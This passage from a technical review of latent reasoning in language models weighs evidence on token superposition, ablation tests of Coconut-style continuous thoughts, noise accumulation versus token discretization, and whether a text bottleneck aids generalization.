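In practice, pretrained models mostly follow the most likely token in a mixture and ignore the second. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step they ran the model on the mixture, then on each of its two most likely tokens alone. The mixture's prediction was nearly identical to the top token's, and often almost completely different from the second token's. They also built mixtures of 60% and 40% by hand at points where the two tokens led to different continuations. The first two or three layers showed signs of both continuations, but the second faded in later layers.

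Most token mixtures contain little to preserve. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that QwQ-32B's mixtures had an average entropy of only about 0.26 bits, and that many of the uncertain ones combined punctuation marks or other tokens unrelated to alternative solutions. Replacing a mixture with its top token left the hidden states almost unchanged.

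To test more balanced mixtures, they gave a smaller model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of random tokens. In its last layers, the model still became confident about one next token, while a copy with random weights did not. The effect grew during pretraining, which they attribute to the model being trained to predict a single next word. However, a confident prediction doesn't prove that the model has dropped the other candidates, since two lines of reasoning can lead to the same next word.

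Plain mixtures also did worse than ordinary sampling on benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. The models averaged 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with mixtures, and 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with ordinary sampling. The researchers attribute the gap to a feedback loop in which the model keeps following its most confident path. Adding random noise to the mixture weights broke the loop, and the models then did better than with ordinary text. So mixtures seem to help, but they need the randomness that text gets from sampling.

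Training can also make mixtures more useful. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compress each stretch of a written solution into a mixture from which the model can reconstruct the remaining steps. They then train the model to produce such mixtures itself. On six mathematics benchmarks, this method beat fine-tuning on written solutions and used reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They report that the mixtures combine several chains of reasoning.

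### Removing the thoughts from a graph search

A vector can seem to contain several paths without the model using them. Causal tests check for this by changing or removing the thoughts and seeing whether the answer changes. Many of these tests use Coconut, which trains an ordinary model to feed back its own hidden states. Its developers designed ProsQA, a graph puzzle in made-up words, to require search, and they took the model's thoughts as evidence of breadth-first search.

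When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the thoughts from four pretrained models fine-tuned in this way, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without them. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first reasoning position and remained so, so the model apparently computed it while processing the question and then copied it from thought to thought. In a model trained to reason in text, the leading candidate was the next node on the path, and the final answer replaced it only at the end.

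In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) added a control that makes the original evidence look even weaker. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the fed-back hidden states. This control model showed the same apparent breadth-first pattern and scored 95.4%, compared with 98.0% for Coconut. Removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its score only to 97.8%. So the pattern can appear without any vector returning to the first layer, and Coconut doesn't need its thoughts to solve the puzzle.

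Models trained from scratch clearly depend on their thoughts in a way that the fine-tuned ones don't. In Rizvi-Martel's tests, two-layer models averaged 96.0% accuracy with their thoughts and 30.9% without them. Their thoughts also gave substantial weight to several possible next nodes, as Zhu's theory predicts. Part of the drop may come from the training, which teaches the model to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without thoughts, the model may name an early node instead of either candidate, which would explain why it scores below the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

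Width mattered more than depth, as the theory suggests. With parameters held at about 15 million, accuracy fell from 96.0% for two layers of width 768 to 72.4% for twelve layers of width 320. The narrow, deep models gained little from continuous thoughts, scoring 70.0% without them.

These results leave open whether pretrained models can use superposition. A pretrained model that can solve the puzzle in one pass is under little pressure to learn a search, and ProsQA may be too easy to require one. Aswal and colleagues found that strongly amplifying certain directions within the thoughts changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts could influence the answer even though removing them made almost no difference.

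### Thoughts that carry arithmetic

Coconut's thoughts matter much more on school arithmetic problems, where removing them cut GPT-2's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% in the same study. The control with fixed tokens scored 26.4%, so feeding back hidden states added about nine percentage points. CODI, which trains continuous thoughts to reproduce the effect of a written solution, scored 25.6% without its thoughts and 41.8% with them, about the same as text reasoning.

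Aswal and colleagues also tested what the thoughts contained. They ran the model on one problem, then inserted the hidden states from its thought positions while it worked on another problem with a different answer. On arithmetic, the swap moved the model's predictions strongly towards the first problem's answer, which would not happen if the thoughts were only placeholders. On the graph puzzle, the swap had no effect.

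In one case, however, continuous thoughts reduced accuracy. A version of Coconut that sometimes trained on stages out of order scored 30.8% on arithmetic with its thoughts and 39.1% without them. It had evidently learned to solve many problems without using the thoughts.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports further evidence that continuous thoughts can affect answers. Cutting the sequence of thoughts off earlier changed more answers, so the first few thoughts had the most influence. Editing the thought vectors without changing their magnitude could also steer the answers.

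### Thoughts from the wrong problem

Removing a thought also changes the format of the input, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the thought's content. Swapping in thoughts from another problem keeps the format and changes only the content.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped thoughts between questions in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. When they swapped written chains of thought, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. When they swapped Coconut's continuous thoughts, it stayed at about 61%. In the other three models, accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points with text and by at most 3.4 points with Coconut.

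The comparison is somewhat unfair to latent reasoning. MMLU depends heavily on knowledge, and the researchers had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, so the thoughts may have been of little use. A written solution to the wrong question can also mislead a model because it is easy to read. Still, the Coconut models clearly answered these questions without relying on the content of their thoughts.

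*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing a model's latent thoughts can be a misleading test of whether their content matters. The paper studies models that learn to reason from pictures of written solutions, which an image encoder turns into a short sequence of vectors. In one such model, deleting the thoughts or replacing them with random vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but accuracy was 42% with thoughts from a different problem and 43% with a constant replacement. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but it made almost no difference which problem they came from. A second system, which rounds its thoughts to a finite list of codes, stayed close to its normal 53% accuracy in every test, although a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the codes.

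In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), Kshirsagar ran a similar set of tests on a chess model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, produces four continuous thoughts before it writes the rest of its analysis and a move. The table gives the share of legal moves in 100 fixed positions:

| What fills the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
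| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average thought, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| All zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the thoughts with an average or random vector made no measurable difference, even when Kshirsagar repeated the tests on 1,000 positions with the later model. Removing them made the model slightly but measurably worse in that larger test. The collapse when the thoughts were set to all zeros is probably weak evidence about reasoning, because the model had never received such an input. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training improved the model's weights and did not give it a scratchpad that it reads while choosing a move.

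That conclusion may not extend to models that reason well. The chess model found the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, which Kshirsagar says is about the same as choosing legal moves at random, so its thoughts may have contained little worth using. Latent training still had some benefit, since after reinforcement learning the latent model made legal moves 61% of the time in the main evaluation, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in text.

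Wei and colleagues trace the problem to letting the model see the question while it answers during training. The model can then be rewarded for a correct answer without using its thoughts, even if it is separately trained to make those thoughts describe a valid solution. Their method, CALR, first trains a reader to answer from vectors without seeing the question. It then freezes the reader and trains the model to produce thoughts from which the reader can recover both the answer and the written solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, CALR scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for an earlier continuous method that also used 32 thoughts. Models may therefore ignore their thoughts because they could succeed in training without using them, which would be easier to fix than a limit on what vectors can hold.

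## Noise, and discretization as error correction

Sceptics dispute the first half of premise 4, that a wide channel stays reliable over long chains of reasoning. They argue that sampling a token at each step keeps the reasoning from drifting, even though it looks wasteful.

Most of the errors that researchers worry about in latent reasoning aren't random. They come from imperfect training, from the limited computation in a forward pass, and from the possibility that, after several continuous thoughts, the model is reading vectors unlike any it was trained on. Researchers usually represent these errors as random noise added to the hidden state, which is easier to analyse and to reproduce in experiments.

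### Tokens as repeaters

The sceptics' argument uses an idea from telephone engineering. A signal fades on a long line, so equipment along the way has to restore it. An analog amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal, so noise accumulates along the line. A digital repeater detects whether it has received a 0 or a 1 and sends a fresh pulse, which removes any noise too small to flip the bit.

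Suppose a line uses +1 volt for a 1 and −1 volt for a 0, and each of its 100 sections adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 volts. With amplifiers, the noise grows to 2 volts by the end, and the receiver gets 31% of the bits wrong. With repeaters, each repeater misreads about one bit in 3.5 million, so about one in 35,000 arrives wrong.

In a language model, the final hidden state is like the incoming signal, and the vocabulary is the list of pulses a repeater can send. In the egg problem, a slightly wrong hidden state might give "36" a probability of 96% instead of 97%. If the model writes "36", the next pass starts from the same embedding as it would have after a perfect hidden state. With a continuous thought, the next pass would start from the wrong vector, and the error would be hard to locate among its thousands of numbers because almost any vector could be a legitimate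 thought.

Larger errors get through in both cases, but sceptics argue that they are easier to fix in text. If the model writes "35" by mistake, the error is at a definite place in the transcript, so the model can reread that line, check it, and try "36" instead. When a chain of vectors drifts a little at every step, there is no single step to go back to and correct.

This advantage depends on the model noticing the mistake. Until it does, every later step uses the wrong number as if it were correct. A token can also do harm when the model is unsure. If the noise on the telephone line rises to 1 volt per section, the line with repeaters gets 50% of the bits wrong, slightly more than the 46% with amplifiers, because each repeater discards information about how uncertain its decision was. Rounding works well only when the noise is small compared with the gap between the options.

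One objection is that a forward pass is already a long series of operations on vectors, with no tokens in between. Six continuous thoughts in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, pass through 72 layers in total, fewer than the 94 in a single pass of Qwen3-235B. So a model trained for it can carry out a fairly long computation without rounding to tokens. Sceptics accept this and expect problems only after hundreds or thousands of passes, but the repeater argument doesn't provide a way to calculate that limit.

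Rounding the numbers inside a model usually makes it slightly worse, which is another objection to the claim that rounding helps. But engineers normally round them after training, so the model has had no chance to adapt. Rounding each number separately is also quite different from choosing the nearest meaningful item on a list.

Writing a token doesn't remove every error, because the attention cache keeps any errors in its vectors. But an error can pass through the cache at most once per layer, whereas with continuous thoughts it can return to the first layer any number of times.

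### Two theorems about accumulating errors

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, turn the repeater argument into two theorems. The first is about text. They define a "sub-decisional" perturbation as noise that changes the scores a model gives to tokens but leaves the same token on top. If *l* is the list of scores without noise and *ε* is the noise, then

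argmax(*l* + *ε*) = argmax(*l*)

where argmax picks the token with the highest score. The theorem says that if all the noise is of this kind, the probability that the last token of the chain differs from the noise-free version is exactly zero.

By assumption, noise never changes the token that a forward pass produces from a given text. The first token is therefore the same with and without noise, so the second forward pass reads the same text and produces the same token, and so on to the end. The proof is correct, but its conclusion, that no token changes, follows almost directly from the assumption.

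Real noise sometimes changes a token. Suppose it changes one in 10,000 on average. QwQ-32B's reasoning on an AIME problem averages 14,082 tokens, and about three in four chains of that length would contain at least one changed token. Many of these changes would be harmless, such as "thus" for "so", but a changed digit might not be.

The theorem also assumes that the model always writes its top-scoring token, whereas reasoning models usually sample. With "36" at 97%, sampling produces a different token in three runs out of a hundred, so it can introduce an error even when the hidden state is perfect. Sampling also doesn't remove small noise completely, since a drop from 97% to 96% changes the token in about one run in a hundred.

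A more informative result in the same paper relates the protection to the model's confidence. If the top token has probability *p*, its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 at 99% but only 0.4 at 60%. When the top two tokens are equally likely, the gap is zero, and the slightest noise decides which way the reasoning goes. Text is therefore very well protected at the many positions where the next token is almost certain, but much less so where several tokens are plausible. A wrong choice may also matter more at those positions.

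Zou, Xiong and Liu see this as a tradeoff. A model that commits firmly to one option calculates reliably but explores poorly. Holding several options in superposition helps it explore, but then even a little noise can cause errors. They suggest that future models should adjust how firmly they commit to suit the task.

The second theorem is about latent reasoning. Each thought is a function *f* of the previous one, plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance *σ*² in each of *d* dimensions. The function has a Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If *L* is 1.1, two thoughts that start one unit apart can be at most 1.1 units apart after one step. After *M* steps, the theorem gives the average squared distance between the noisy thought and the noise-free one as

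*dσ*² · (1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²)

When *L* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *M* · *dσ*². The table shows the result as a multiple of *dσ*², the squared error that a single step adds:

| *L* | After 6 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | about 904 million |

For *L* of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, taking square roots gives typical errors after 100 steps of 2.3, 10 and 30,000 times the error from one step. A small difference in *L* therefore decides whether the error matters. When *L* is 0.9, the error is within 1% of its ceiling after 22 steps and stays there however long the chain is. Zou, Xiong and Liu write that error "still accumulates" even for stable functions, which is true, but they don't mention this ceiling.

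### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The theorem states an equality, but its proof shows only that the formula is an upper bound on the error. A Lipschitz constant measures the worst stretching anywhere in the space, and the model's thoughts may never come near the points where it occurs.

A function of a single number shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each step replaces *x* with tanh(3*x*), which always lies between −1 and 1. Near zero this function triples distances, so *L* is 3. But repeated steps move any positive starting value towards 0.995 and any negative one towards −0.995, and near those points the function shrinks distances to about 3% of their original size. If each step also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all of the error at any time comes from the latest step. The formula gives a squared error after 100 steps that is about 3 × 10⁹⁴ times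 that of one step, which is impossible because *x* stays close to the range from −1 to 1.

The function stores one bit, the sign of *x*, and protects it from noise without choosing a token. Each step pulls *x* back towards the nearer of two stable values, much as a repeater restores a digital signal. The chance that noise flips the bit is far below one in a quadrillion per step.

A function with *L* below 1 everywhere also keeps errors small, but it shrinks all differences, including the one between a thought that means "5 eggs broke" and one that means "6 eggs broke". With *L* at 0.9, at most 0.003% of that difference is left after 100 steps, unless the model attends to the question again. To be reliable without losing information, a model has to shrink small differences and preserve large ones.

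The formula could also underestimate the error, because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent and average to zero. If imperfect training pushes every thought slightly in the same direction, 100 steps with *L* equal to 1 produce 100 times the error of one step, compared with ten times for random noise. The theorem measures only how far a thought moves, which may or may not change the answer.

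Zou, Xiong and Liu tested their theory on GPT-2 with six latent steps. They added increasing amounts of noise while the model solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy with text stayed flat at first and then dropped sharply, while accuracy with latent reasoning declined from the start. The repeater argument predicts this pattern, but six steps are too few to show how errors behave in a long chain. After six steps, the typical error in the formula differs by less than a factor of two between *L* = 0.9 and *L* = 1.1.

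The placement of the noise also favoured text. In the text model, the noise entered the last hidden state just before the model chose a token, so the choice could remove it immediately. It never reached the attention cache, where later positions would have read it. In the latent model, the noise entered the vector that the next step received. This is a fair test of noise in the top-layer state, but errors also arise in lower layers.

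Another part of the paper is hard to reconcile with growing errors. To prove that latent reasoning explores well, Zou, Xiong and Liu assume that its thoughts converge to a fixed point or settle into a bounded region, and they show examples in which six successive thoughts get closer and closer together. If the thoughts approach a stable fixed point, small errors near that point shrink.

### What noise does to a network's memory

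Theorists studied noise in vectors long before language models could reason in them. They mostly worked on recurrent networks, whose only memory is a vector of fixed size. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, without noise, recurrent networks with real-valued weights can decide any formal language (any set of strings) given exponential time. This includes problems that no computer can solve, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

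The power comes from the weights. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight can store a yes-or-no answer for every possible input, and the network only has to read the right digit. The same paper proves that the number of digits a network needs grows only linearly with its running time. Even so, a million steps could need about a million digits, and real models usually store each number in 16 bits.

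Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that noise completely removes this advantage. They consider any system whose state is a bounded vector, with noise that spreads each state smoothly over its surroundings. If the system must answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount, then however small the noise is, it can recognize only regular languages, the ones a finite automaton can recognize.

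A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but it can't check that brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, because that requires counting without limit. Roughly speaking, noise makes nearby vectors impossible to tell apart, so a bounded space has room for only finitely many distinguishable vectors.

So latent reasoning can't gain unlimited power by storing information in ever finer decimals. But a finite number of states can still be enormous. Even the lowest packing estimate, 830 bits, allows 2⁸³⁰ distinguishable vectors. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a transformer that reasons in vectors, because its attention cache grows with every step, so its state doesn't have a fixed size.

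Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language, some recurrent network recognizes it with perfect reliability as long as no single disturbance exceeds a certain size. Similarly, the tanh function preserves one bit without error as long as the noise never pushes *x* past zero.

Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise can't remember whether its input began with a 0. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, there is at least a small probability *c* at every step that it moves the network to a state unrelated to its past. Any difference between two histories therefore shrinks to at most 1 − *c* of its previous size at each step, and after enough steps only the most recent input matters.

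The same limit applies to discrete machines, which weakens this as an argument for tokens. Maass and Sontag note that Michael Rabin proved the matching result in 1963 for finite automata that can jump at random from any state to any other. A line of digital repeaters also eventually loses its message if every repeater occasionally makes a mistake. In practice, what matters is how long the memory lasts, and with a good design it can last far longer than any chain of reasoning. Text helps by keeping earlier tokens instead of overwriting them, but latent feedback keeps its earlier steps too.

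Reliability does cost capacity, which affects the bandwidth argument. Vectors can correct errors only if most possible vectors go unused, so that noise rarely turns one permitted vector into another. Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise gives the most that remains:

½ · log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits per number

If the noise is as strong as the signal, each number can carry half a bit, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry 2,048 bits. That is still as much as about 120 tokens. This figure assumes an ideal code, which a trained model may not find. The need for error correction is therefore a good argument for some kind of rounding, but a weak argument for rounding to a list as short as a vocabulary. A latent model could in principle round each thought to one of a vast number of codes, and some models already use finite lists of codes.

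### Learning to stay on course

Networks can also learn to resist noise without a designer choosing the stable states. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) is about analog chips, which save power but calculate imprecisely. Ordinary recurrent networks lost accuracy sharply as the noise increased. Networks trained with noise added after every matrix multiplication tolerated it much better, in some experiments even when the noise was as strong as the signal.

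*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that training with noise made a network's hidden vectors gather in a few separate clusters. Each input symbol moved the network from one cluster to another, as in a finite automaton. The network always returned to its normal behaviour after small disturbances, and it handled sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those it was trained on with no apparent loss of accuracy. In effect, it had learned to round its own hidden vectors, though on tasks that need only a few states.

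Designers of latent reasoning systems use the same technique. *LaDiR* (2025), which generates latent thoughts by gradually removing noise, first trains an encoder to turn written steps into vectors. It adds Gaussian noise to the vectors during this training, and it performed best with a fairly large standard deviation of 3.

The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer. Training it with *k* passes over the text covers only *k* − 1 consecutive feedback steps, but generating text requires hundreds.

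Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for 75% of the batches and two passes for the rest. The model worked well for the number of passes it had trained on, but with more passes its hidden states became unstable and its predictions worsened. They then used three passes for 3% of the batches, in place of some of the two-pass ones. With this schedule, prediction quality stayed flat through 30 passes, and the change in the hidden state from one pass to the next shrank to a low, steady level. The model remained stable at 1,000 passes.

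So errors in a feedback loop don't have to grow, and keeping them from growing took little extra training. But the same schedule failed when they trained on 400 billion tokens, and the loop became stable again only when they used four passes in the last stage, or three passes for the whole final quarter of training. They don't know why three passes are usually enough. They also added a little noise to the hidden state during training, but in a smaller test the loop was just as stable without it.

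These results may not apply to continuous thoughts that replace text, because with latent feedback every step also receives the embedding of a sampled token, which doesn't drift. Wang and colleagues suspect that this fixed part of the input is one reason the loop settles so quickly.

The loop could also be stable because it forgets, as the near-exact rebuilding of the cache from finished text suggests. But it seems to carry some useful information over longer stretches, based on a test by Wang and colleagues. They gave the model code that repeatedly overwrote eight yes-or-no variables, asked for the latest value of one, and checked how well a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's early layers. Feedback at the last token alone helped less when there were more overwrites, and feedback throughout the sequence worked best.

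### Adding noise to trained models

Several groups have added noise directly to the thoughts of latent reasoners, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the noise was added and whether the model was using its thoughts at all.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that text reasoning did far worse than latent reasoning when noise was added to the embeddings of the reasoning tokens after the model had finished reasoning. Accuracy with text reasoning fell almost to zero, whereas Coconut, running on a Llama model, fell from about 34% to 20% on GSM8K. Text reasoning looked robust in the GPT-2 experiment because the noise was added before the model chose each token, so rounding could remove it, which was not possible here because the tokens had already been chosen.

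The researchers think Coconut withstood the noise because it was partly bypassing its latent steps, not because those steps were robust. On the graph puzzle ProsQA, noise seriously hurt only CoLaR, a method that gives the model more guidance about what its latent steps should contain. The noise hardly affected the other latent methods, which fits the earlier finding that Coconut can solve ProsQA with its latent steps removed.

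*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) mixed noise into Coconut's thoughts in different proportions. The model answered each GSM8K problem five times, and without noise at least one answer was right for 39.2% of problems. This share hardly fell with up to 20% noise, and the most common answer stayed the same for 76% of problems. When noise replaced the thoughts completely, the share was still 12.6%. These results show that the thoughts mattered for many problems, but that small disturbances to them did little harm, at least over a few steps. This conflicts with the immediate decline in the GPT-2 experiment, although the two tests measured noise and accuracy differently.

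*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports an even flatter curve on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its model produces latent thoughts with a normalizing flow, a method that turns simple random numbers into complicated ones in a reversible way. The paper added so much noise that the thoughts had almost nothing in common with the originals (their cosine similarity fell from 1 to 0.116). The share of problems solved on the first try fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, which is within the margin of error.

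This result may overstate how well the thoughts resist noise. The text of the programs changed a great deal, and the researchers conclude that the thoughts determine which solution the model writes, not whether it can solve the problem. If so, the test provides little evidence about how noise affects thoughts that hold an intermediate result the answer depends on. The researchers also added the noise to a finished sequence of thoughts, so errors could not build up from one thought to the next.

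Noise can also be in the question itself. *CoLT* (2026), a latent reasoning method for models that handle images, lost less accuracy than text reasoning when the researchers blurred or covered parts of the pictures, misspelled words or deleted parts of the question. They argue that written reasoning turns a misreading into a definite statement and then builds on it, while a vector can represent several readings at once. Repeaters have the same drawback as written reasoning, since a repeater that misreads a bit sends the wrong bit at full strength.

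*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found latent reasoning generally more vulnerable to deliberate attacks than written reasoning. In text-only models, misleading words placed before the question changed the latent thoughts considerably, especially if they contained numbers. In models that also handle images, the thoughts changed little, and replacing or removing them often made hardly any difference, so the vulnerability of these models must come mostly from something else. The paper concludes that compressing a long written chain into a few vectors doesn't automatically preserve the chain's ability to correct its own errors.

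If tokens protect reasoning against noise, a model might get most of the benefit by writing only some of them. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su et al., 2026) describes VITAL, a system in which a small added network decides at each step whether the model writes a token or feeds its hidden state back unchanged. The training examples keep only the 20% of tokens in each step of a written solution that a separate model scored as most important, and a single latent step replaces each stretch in between. VITAL's written tokens include many more numbers, and fewer function words and punctuation marks, than an ordinary chain of thought.

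Zhou and colleagues then ran a noise test similar to the GPT-2 one, using Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K. VITAL lost clearly less accuracy than Coconut, as expected from the repeater argument.

It also mattered which tokens the model wrote. In tests without added noise on four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 65.4% when it wrote the most important tokens, 64.1% with random ones and 62.1% with the least important. Coconut, which wrote none, scored 62.0%. This suggests that in short chains like these, a token helps mainly by recording something that later steps need. Every written token interrupts the chain of vectors and removes small errors, so if that were the main benefit, the least important tokens should also have helped, but they made almost no difference.

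## Whether a text bottleneck helps generalization

The other half of premise 4 is that what a model learns to do with a wider channel carries over to new problems. Some sceptics think reasoning generalizes better when it has to pass through text. They mostly mean out-of-distribution generalization, or success on problems that differ systematically from the training examples, for instance by being longer.

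Four claims often run together in this debate:

- A narrow channel makes a model drop irrelevant details, so it has fewer accidental patterns to rely on.
- A small set of symbols that mean the same thing everywhere helps a model deal with new combinations of familiar parts.
- Text keeps a model close to the human writing it learned from, and nobody has a comparable collection of latent thoughts.
- A model that writes its steps down can reread them, find mistakes and try again.

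These claims favour different designs, because a narrow channel need not be discrete, and a discrete channel need not use words. If the benefit comes from discreteness, for example, a developer could replace English with a private code without losing the benefit.

### Dropping irrelevant detail

Suppose that in a model's training problems, the answer happens to be even whenever the question mentions Ana. If the model passes on its whole hidden state at each step, it can carry "Ana" to the last step and use it as a clue, which will fail on new problems. It can't do this if it passes on only an intermediate result, such as "36", because the name is lost.

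Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, worked out a mathematical version of this idea for networks whose parts send each other vectors. They cut each vector into *G* segments and replace each segment with the nearest entry in a learned list of *L* vectors, called a codebook. One theorem takes each possible message and compares its contribution to the average score on *n* training examples with its true contribution. If scores lie between −1 and 1, then with probability 1 − *δ* the difference is at most

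√((*G* ln *L* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

*G* ln *L* is the channel's capacity in nats (natural-log units) rather than bits. The more a message can carry, the more examples a network needs before its training score reliably indicates its performance on new examples. For vectors of *m* unrounded numbers, *m* ln(4√(*nm*)) replaces *G* ln *L*, and the bound gains another term for sensitivity to noise. With a million examples and *δ* at 5%, the bound is about 0.003 for one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and at least 0.16 for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

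The theorem covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to longer or less familiar problems. Both figures are upper bounds, and a network that sends wide messages may do much better than its bound. The best objection to the claim is that attention still lets the model look back at "Ana" in the question, so reasoning in text doesn't remove such clues.

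The same paper did test networks under changed conditions. Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move in a grid world with five objects, then tested them with three or two. Rounding the messages significantly improved the predictions. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to predict movement in eight Atari games and tested them on sequences that began at a different point in the game. Rounding raised the average score in all eight, for example from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five.

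A channel of intermediate width scored highest on questions about how two objects in a picture relate to each other. An ordinary transformer scored 76%. Rounding each message in 16 segments raised the score to 84%, and using eight segments raised it to 88%. With a single segment, the narrowest setting, the score averaged 80.5% and varied a lot between runs.

In one kind of network, Liu and colleagues also found that rounding the messages between modules worked much better than rounding the inputs or the updates to each module's own memory. They expected this because they argue that specialized modules need a common language. Successive forward passes of one language model may need one less, since they share all their weights. However, latent feedback has to connect the model's top and bottom layers, which do different work.

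### Reusing symbols in new combinations

Whenever a model writes "36", the next pass starts from the same embedding. If the model has learned to subtract from 36 in egg problems, it can use that skill in a train timetable problem. A hidden state that represents 36 may look different in the two problems, and then the model might have to learn the skill twice.

Researchers call a representation compositional if its meaning follows in a regular way from the meanings of its parts. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this into a ratio:

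*C*(*Z*) = *K*(*Z*) / *K*(*Z* | *W*)

*Z* is a collection of vectors, and *W* is the set of symbol sequences that describes them most efficiently. *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The numerator is the total length of the symbols, the rule that turns them into vectors, and the corrections for the rule's errors, which together reproduce the vectors. The denominator is the same total without the symbols. If the full description takes 1,000 bits and the rule and corrections take 100 of them, the score is 10.

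A high score means that the vectors hold a lot of information but can still be built from their parts by a simple rule. Simple rules tend to work for new combinations, so a vision model trained on images of cows and beaches separately should also work on images of a cow on a beach.

A continuous vector can be highly compositional by this definition. Elmoznino and colleagues stress that the sequences in *W* are not sentences in any human language, and the model never has to write them. The definition is therefore a reason to want thoughts with a regular structure, but rounding to symbols is only one way to get that structure.

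Research on emergent languages also weakens the case for a link between compositionality and generalization. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had one network describe objects to another in symbols whose meanings the pair had to invent. Many pairs could communicate about new combinations of attributes, but those with more compositional codes did not generalize better. However, new networks learned compositional codes more easily. Every pair used discrete symbols, so the study can't show whether vectors would have done as well.

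### Arithmetic on graphs four times larger

The clearest evidence that discretization helps is from Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. Each problem is a list of equations such as

*a* = 20, *b* = 6, *c* = *a* + *b*, *d* = *c* × *b*

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Here *c* is 3, because 26 leaves a remainder of 3, and *d* is 18. The variables form a graph in which each one depends on earlier ones. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on graphs of up to 32 variables and tested them on graphs of up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right.

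Their latent model runs the same layers over the whole problem repeatedly, and each run should solve the variables one level deeper in the graph. In the example, the first run fills in *a* and *b*, the second *c* and the third *d*. During training, the model receives the correct values for every level it should have reached. The number of runs increases with the depth of the graph, so larger problems get more computation.

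Each position has four slots, for the type of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value. In the discrete version, the model picks the most likely entry for each slot after every run, and the next run starts from the embeddings of those entries.

Last, Altabaa and colleagues added training in error correction. They occasionally replaced some values with wrong ones between runs, so the model had to learn to detect a value that didn't fit its equation and repair it on the next run.

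| Method | Result after training on up to 32 variables |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Failed on all but small graphs |
| Reasoning in text | Nearly perfect up to 32, good up to about 40, then a rapid decline |
| Continuous latent states | Better than text on larger graphs, with a slow decline |
| Discrete latent states | Clearly better than continuous states |
| Discrete states with error correction | Nearly perfect at every size up to 128 |

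Altabaa and colleagues attribute the continuous model's slow decline to accumulating noise, which discretization removes. Discretization also makes training easier, because the correct symbols for each stage are known in advance and the model can be trained on all stages at once.

Discretization can't be the whole explanation, however, because the text model also rounded every step to a token, yet failed much sooner than the continuous model. Some text models copied the equations correctly but got the values wrong. The latent models could also work on the entire graph in each run, while the text model had to handle variables one at a time in a growing transcript.

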